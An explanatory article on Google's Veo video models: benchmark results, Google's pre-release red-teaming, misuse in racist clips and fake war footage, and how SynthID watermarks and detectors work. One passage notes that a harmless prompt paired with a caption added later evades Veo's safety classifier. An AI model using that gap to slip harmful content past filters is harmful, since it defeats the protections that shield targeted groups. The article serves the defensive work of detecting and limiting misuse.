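Every model failed at music. One prompt from Zhou and colleagues asks for a guitarist to play the A above middle C four times. The researchers convert the sound into notes and check them against the prompt. The two versions of Veo 3.1 scored 3 and 5 out of 100, and the best of the twelve systems, the open model Ovi, scored 11. The clips sounded like the right instrument, but the notes were more or less random. Models also left out sounds when a prompt asked for several at once, such as music, footsteps and speech.

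Veo 3.1 Fast came first overall with 67.9 points, ahead of the Quality version with 66.3 and Sora 2 with 64.2. That order depends heavily on the weighting. Seven detailed tests, on things such as readable text, stable faces and physics, make up 60 per cent of the total. On those tests alone, Sora 2 averages 67.3, against 65.4 for Quality and 64.7 for Fast. Sora 2 fell behind overall because its timing was poorer and its clips got lower marks for look and sound. Someone making a video about chemistry might reasonably choose a different model from someone filming a conversation.

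### Physics

Google claims in its model card that Veo 3 can "convincingly simulate real-world physics". Two of the seven detailed tests in *AVGen-Bench* are relevant to this claim, although they cover Veo 3.1 rather than Veo 3. The first uses an existing scoring model, VideoPhy-2, to rate how plausibly things move, and the pass mark is 4 out of 5. Veo 3.1 Fast scored 3.68 and Veo 3.1 Quality scored 3.74, so both failed. Sora 2 narrowly passed with 4.05.

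The second test measures whether the right thing happens in the clip. Some prompts describe an experiment without its result, so the video model has to supply it. A prompt about a Newton's cradle, for example, describes the row of hanging balls but not how many should swing out at the other end. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, lists what a viewer should see and then checks the clip against that list. Veo's two versions scored 67.4 and 68.5 out of 100, and Sora 2 scored 79.0. Almost every model got sodium in water wrong. The metal should float and react on the surface, but it often sank or just changed colour.

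Small differences on this second test are not meaningful. When Zhou and colleagues scored the same Veo 3.1 Fast clips three more times, the results ranged from 69.2 to 73.1, all above the published 67.4. Sora's lead is too large to be explained by this variation. Judge bias is also unlikely to explain it, since a Google model scored Google's clips.

### Mazes and other visual puzzles

Wiedemer and colleagues, all from Google DeepMind, asked whether Veo could solve visual problems zero-shot, meaning from an instruction alone, with no training for the task. In a maze task, the first frame showed a red circle, which had to slide along the white path to a green circle without crossing a wall.

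The study covers 18,384 videos. For 62 tasks, the researchers generated twelve clips each and judged how many succeeded. They measured performance more carefully on seven other tasks, comparing Veo 3 with Veo 2. The gap was often very large. Given ten attempts at each 5×5 maze, Veo 3 solved 78 per cent of the mazes at least once, a measure called pass@10, while Veo 2 solved only 14 per cent.

Ten attempts make a weak model look much stronger. If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, then:

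$$\text{pass@}10 = 1-(1-p)^{10}$$

Veo 3's result of 78 per cent gives a $p$ of about 14 per cent, and Veo 2's result of 14 per cent gives about 1.5 per cent. On that assumption, Veo 3 was roughly nine times as likely as Veo 2 to solve a maze on a given attempt, but would still fail six times out of seven. The real average success rate per attempt may be higher, because mazes differ in difficulty. In the extreme case, Veo 3 would solve 78 per cent of the mazes every time and the rest never, so its success rate per attempt would also be 78 per cent. Ten attempts help only if someone can identify a successful one. The researchers had a program that checked each path, but a film-maker has to watch all ten clips.

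Results on the other tasks were mixed. Veo 3 scored 0.77 at tracing the edges of objects, against 0.90 for the best specialized system. It could complete visual analogies that involved a change of colour or size, but it did worse than random guessing on those that involved reflection or rotation, which points to a systematic mistake.

Veo's scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the task was to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best prompt beat the worst by 40 percentage points for recognizable shapes and by 64 for random patterns, on a single attempt. Veo also separated objects more accurately against a green background than a white one, possibly because its training data included many green screens. The researchers reasonably conclude that their scores are a lower bound on what Veo can do, but a user who doesn't know the best wording will get worse results than the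 published ones.

The prompt rewriter may also have contributed to the gain. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on the mazes, so it is unlikely that a language model solved them alone. But if Google improved the rewriter between Veo 2 and Veo 3, clearer instructions could have helped, though probably not enough to explain a jump from 14 to 78 per cent.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) were less impressed with Veo 3 in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* Their benchmark, MME-CoF, covers twelve kinds of reasoning, including geometry, counting, physics and medical images. They generated six videos per prompt and rated each one good, moderate or bad. Veo 3 could follow a short path with few branches and find a large, distinct object in a photograph. It failed almost every time on longer routes with many turns. It also lost track of small objects in cluttered scenes, and when it folded flat shapes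 into solids, the sides often failed to line up or passed through each other. Guo and colleagues call current video models "not yet reliable" as reasoners on their own and suggest pairing them with models built for reasoning.

The two studies disagree more about what should count as success than about the facts. Wiedemer and colleagues treat any success rate above zero as a sign that the model has the ability, and a rate near one as a sign that it is reliable. A model with a 14 per cent chance of solving a maze on each attempt would solve it at least once in six tries about 60 per cent of the time. That would be enough to show the ability, but the model would be far too unreliable to depend on.

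## Tracing Veo clips and limiting their misuse

### Google's tests before the release

Before releasing Veo 3, Google tested whether people could use it to do harm. Its staff ran large sets of prompts designed to break the company's rules on hate speech, deepfakes, misinformation, sexual content and violence. Red teams, testers who act as attackers, looked for further gaps. Google reports that the tests found violations of its rules and that it fixed specific problems before launch. It gives no figures, so outsiders can't tell how often the final model's output still broke them.

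To test for bias, Google generated 16 videos for each of 140 professions, 2,240 in all, and found that Veo tended to show people with lighter skin when the prompt didn't mention race.

Google also checked Veo for more extreme dangers, such as the ability to make viral fundraising clips or video lessons in basic cybersecurity skills. It found little evidence of risk. Veo was poor at writing text and made small mistakes that, in Google's view, marked its videos as clearly fake. It also tended towards cinematic footage with frequent cuts and dramatic camera angles. Google argued that this style made it difficult to produce realistic coercive videos, because real ones would look less polished.

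The only Veo ability that stood out was making deepfakes from a still image. Google called these deepfakes "quite good", but worse than those from dedicated tools and much harder to control, especially the speech. Google adds in its model card that SynthID, its invisible watermark, partly mitigates the problem.

In one of these tests, Google checked whether Veo could show missile attacks that might circulate as real events and cause panic. It concluded that the model got the appearance, launch and interception of missiles wrong, and was not accurate enough to be of much help to bad actors. In hindsight, technical accuracy looks like the wrong standard for this test. It suits a training video about weapons, but frightened viewers don't check flight dynamics, and about a month later a newspaper posted a Veo missile clip as real.

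### The clips that spread

In the first days after the release, many users imitated common online formats, such as street interviews and videos of people unpacking their shopping. These formats are meant to look low-budget, so Veo's tendency to produce cinematic footage was evidently not much of an obstacle.

Some viewers took Veo clips for real even when the label was visible. An eight-second clip that went viral in mid-June 2025 shows a television reporter in Mexico City watching a motorcyclist fall into a flooded pothole. Annie Lab's *AI video made with Google model confused internet users* (2025) identified it as a Veo video from the logo in the bottom right corner and from its SynthID watermark.

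Media Matters' *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop*, published on 1 July 2025, describes dozens of racist and antisemitic clips on TikTok, many depicting Black people as monkeys or criminals. The most popular, in which a police officer shoots at a Black person, had 14.2 million views. Another, with a million views, was a cheerful video diary set in a Nazi concentration camp.

The evidence that Veo made the clips is uneven. All of them ran for at most eight seconds or were assembled from pieces no longer than that. Some had a "Veo" label, but others had only a hashtag, a username or visible errors to suggest AI. Media Matters wrote that the clips were "seemingly" Veo's, and the evidence for the unlabeled ones supports no stronger claim. The article includes no comment from Google or TikTok.

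TikTok's rules already banned content that dehumanizes racial and ethnic groups. In October, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *New AI video tools are fuelling violent racism on TikTok* (2025) reported on AI videos with almost 8.5 million views that broke the platform's rules on violence and hate speech. TikTok's enforcement had not kept up, whichever tools made the videos.

The evidence of Veo's use is stronger for several fake videos from the fighting between Israel and Iran in June 2025. The Tehran Times, an Iranian news outlet, posted a video that supposedly showed an Iranian missile hitting Tel Aviv. The Star's *Tech-fueled misinformation distorts Iran-Israel fighting* (2025) reports that the Veo watermark was still visible at the bottom. GetReal Security, a company that detects manipulated media, linked other clips of wrecked aircraft and buildings to Veo 3. A month earlier,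 Google had announced in *SynthID Detector* that it was partnering with GetReal on detecting watermarks.

Another clip from that month shows a crowd of supposed Israelis pleading with Iran for peace. Users also passed it off as a protest in Los Angeles. The fact-checking site Factly found a visible Veo mark and misspelt placards, and both SynthID and Hive, a commercial AI detector, gave positive results. In *Videos made with Veo-3 circulate amid Iran-Israel Conflict claims*, Abrar attributed three videos to Veo 3, including one in which a man in uniform announces in English that half of Israel is gone.

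A similar fake appeared in 2026, a clip of captured soldiers that drew more than 15,000 likes and about 900 comments on X within three days (Annie Lab, 2026). A second post, with over 6,000 likes, claimed that the soldiers were 43 Americans seized by Iran in the Strait of Hormuz, although they wore Israeli flags on their sleeves. Annie Lab and the Indian outlet NewsMeter both got a positive result from SynthID.

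A positive result points to Google's tools in general, not to Veo specifically. But the fact-check dates from early April, and Google did not introduce Gemini Omni until May, so Veo is by far the most likely source. EBU Spotlight's *Wave of AI videos falsely depict Israeli airstrikes in Syria* likewise says only that clips flagged by SynthID were "most likely" made with Veo.

Fact-checkers could identify these clips because they still had their marks. A list of confirmed Veo fakes may miss clips without marks, so it is a poor guide to how many exist. Google has generally responded by letting more people check for the marks, starting with a small group of testers in May 2025.

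### Can people tell without a detector?

Under good conditions, most people can usually spot a Veo clip. In *Evaluating Visual Realism of AI-Generated Videos with Eye Tracking*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2026) showed 40 adults 20 five-second clips each. Half were real recordings of simple physical events, and Veo 3.1 generated the other half, each from the first frame of a real recording. The researchers cropped out the visible watermark. The participants knew that some clips were AI-generated and watched each clip twice before answering. They were right 78.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing.

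That is probably close to the best case, because Veo is weak at physical events and people scrolling through a feed don't expect a test. In one clip, a dispenser pours juice but the water level never changes. People mostly watched the stream of juice on the first viewing and paid more attention to the water level on the second.

*Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025) reports a much worse result from 87 people who judged silent clips online. They called 43 per cent of the Veo 3 clips AI-generated, but also 36 per cent of the real ones, so their judgments depended little on whether a clip was real. The study used only six Veo clips, though, and the designers who made them had picked the best of several attempts.

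### Checking a suspicious clip

The quickest checks come first, and the last one matters whatever the others show.

1. **Look for a visible label.** This may be the word "Veo" in a corner or an AI label from the platform. A missing label means very little.
2. **Read the Content Credentials.** These are signed metadata that record how someone made and edited a file, under a standard called C2PA. Platforms often strip metadata when users upload a file, so it helps to find the earliest copy.
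3. **Run a SynthID detector.** Google's detector looks for the invisible watermark in the picture and the sound.
4. **Find the original source and the context.** Who posted the clip first, and has anyone else reported the event? The Israeli flags on the "American" soldiers needed no software to spot.

The fourth step still matters after a positive result, because Google also watermarks material that its tools have only edited. For example, a real recording with an altered background could carry the watermark.

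The interface can also fail even when the watermark is intact. For *Google Gemini SynthID AI Watermark Detector Appears To Mix Up Results*, Schenk (2026) uploaded real and generated files to the Gemini chatbot, one after the other. In every test, Gemini repeated its answer about the first file when asked about the second, so it cleared generated videos or flagged real ones depending only on the order. Google said on 16 July 2026 that it had fixed the fault, and Schenk's own tests supported this. Starting a new chat for each file is still an easy precaution.

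### How SynthID hides and reads a signal

Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, explain the system for pictures, which Google also uses on video frames. It has two neural networks. An encoder makes tiny changes to the pixels of a finished picture, and a decoder gives any picture a score for whether those changes are present. In simplified notation, the training problem is:

$$\min_{f,g}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\tau}\left[\ell(g(\tau(f(x))),+1)+\ell(g(\tau(x)),-1)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,f(x))\le\epsilon$$

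- $x$ is a picture, $f$ is the encoder and $f(x)$ is the marked picture.
- $g$ is the decoder, which should answer +1 for a marked picture and −1 for an unmarked one.
- $\tau$ is a random everyday change, such as compression or resizing.
- $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pictures and changes.
- $d$ measures how different two pictures look to a person, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference allowed.

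The first penalty trains the networks to recover the mark after ordinary handling, and the second trains the decoder not to detect a mark in unmarked pictures. A more visible mark would be easier to recover, but $\epsilon$ limits how visible it can be. After training, engineers choose the threshold score above which the decoder reports a watermark. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more marked pictures.

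The encoder can also hide a short message, for example to distinguish one model or customer from another. The decoder reads this message separately from detecting the watermark, so it can still recognize the watermark when the message is too damaged to read. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any model without rebuilding it for each new version of Veo.

SynthID marks a video's frames and soundtrack separately, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. The audio mark is in the waveform. Google says the Gemini app scans both tracks of an uploaded video and reports which segments carry a mark. If someone replaces the sound in a Veo clip, the picture can still test positive. A real video with a generated voice would show a mark only in the audio.

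### How often it is wrong

Gowal and colleagues tested a version of SynthID meant for outside partners on 10,000 photographs, with 30 kinds of alteration. At a threshold that would falsely flag 0.1 per cent of unmarked pictures, the decoder found 99.98 per cent of the marked ones on average, and 99.72 per cent when every alteration was at its most severe. The best competing method found 90.62 and 83.37 per cent. Even so, a watermark can weaken or disappear, according to Google's help page *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*.

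These are Google's own figures for still images, and they don't apply to Veo clips. A detector that checked each of the 192 frames in an eight-second clip, with independent errors and a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per frame, would wrongly flag about 17 per cent of real clips if it counted any single hit as a positive. Google presumably combines the frames more carefully, but the paper gives no error rates for video or sound, which is a serious gap because Veo's selling point is that it generates both.

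An independent test on images suggests that false alarms are rare and that missing watermarks are the larger problem. In *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026), none of the non-AI images triggered the detector. But of 200 images generated by an OpenAI model and shared on X, only 36 carried SynthID. OpenAI was still introducing the watermark at the time, so most of the others probably never had it.

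### Who can check, and for whose marks

Simons (2026) reported in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account has been able to use Google's detector website since 7 October 2026. Google had previously limited it to selected testers for more than a year, although Gemini users could check videos starting in December 2025. The check runs on Google's servers, which may concern journalists with sensitive footage.

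Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao as partners whose marks the website can read, with Apple to follow. PPC Land also names the voice company ElevenLabs as an adopter. Meta and ByteDance use their own watermarks and detectors, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), a fact-checking service of the European Broadcasting Union. Anyone who wants to rule out the main generators must therefore upload the same clip to several websites. NVIDIA has built a detector that looks for statistical traces of AI generation instead of a watermark, but EBU Spotlight had mixed results with the demo.

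Suppose 1,000 fake clips are circulating, 300 of them carry SynthID, and the mark is still readable in 90 per cent of those. The detector would find 270 fakes and miss 730, of which 700 don't carry the mark and 30 have a mark that is no longer readable.

If we add 9,000 real clips, so that one clip in ten is fake, and assume the 0.1 per cent false alarm rate from the image tests applies here, the detector wrongly flags nine real clips. Of its 279 positive results, 270 are correct, so a positive result raises the chance that a clip is fake from 10 per cent to about 97 per cent. Among the 9,721 clips with a negative result, 730 are fake, so a negative result lowers that chance only to 7.5 per cent and doesn't show that a clip is real.

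### Watermarks, filters and labels

The best argument for watermarking is that it doesn't need the uploader's cooperation, since Google can mark every Veo clip automatically. A positive result can settle a dispute about a war video in minutes. It also shows where the clip came from, which a general AI detector may not.

Few people will check clips for watermarks themselves. According to PPC Land, Google had watermarked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, while people had used the check in Gemini 50 million times, or about once for every 2,000 marked items. Watermarks are more useful when a platform checks for them on everyone's behalf. YouTube already adds an AI label when it detects SynthID or Content Credentials, and the uploader can't change the label.

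The racist TikTok clips are the best argument for putting prompt filters and moderation first. Media Matters points out that hateful messages don't have to look real to reinforce racist beliefs. Many viewers knew the clips were AI-generated, so a watermark or label would have changed little. Refusing to generate the clips, or removing them before they reached millions of people, would have helped.

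Google partly foresaw a weakness in its filters. Its technical report explains that harmless text and a harmless video can be hateful in combination, so Google's safety classifier checks both. But someone can ask Veo for monkeys running wild in a restaurant and add a racist caption later on TikTok, where Google's filter can't check it. A filter strict enough to block every such prompt would also block many innocent animal videos. Google notes that a model that refused every request would comply with its safety policy but be useless.

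So the hateful clips are mainly a job for TikTok's moderators, who can see the caption and the video together. For fake war footage, automatic labels based on watermarks look like the better approach, provided platforms can read more than one company's marks. Since 2 August 2026, EU law has required companies to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated media. The accompanying code of practice, which Google signed in July, calls for at least two kinds of mark on video. Companies that signed it have until 2 February 2027 to make their detection systems work together. That could reduce the 730 missed clips in the example, but not those made with open models whose users add no mark.
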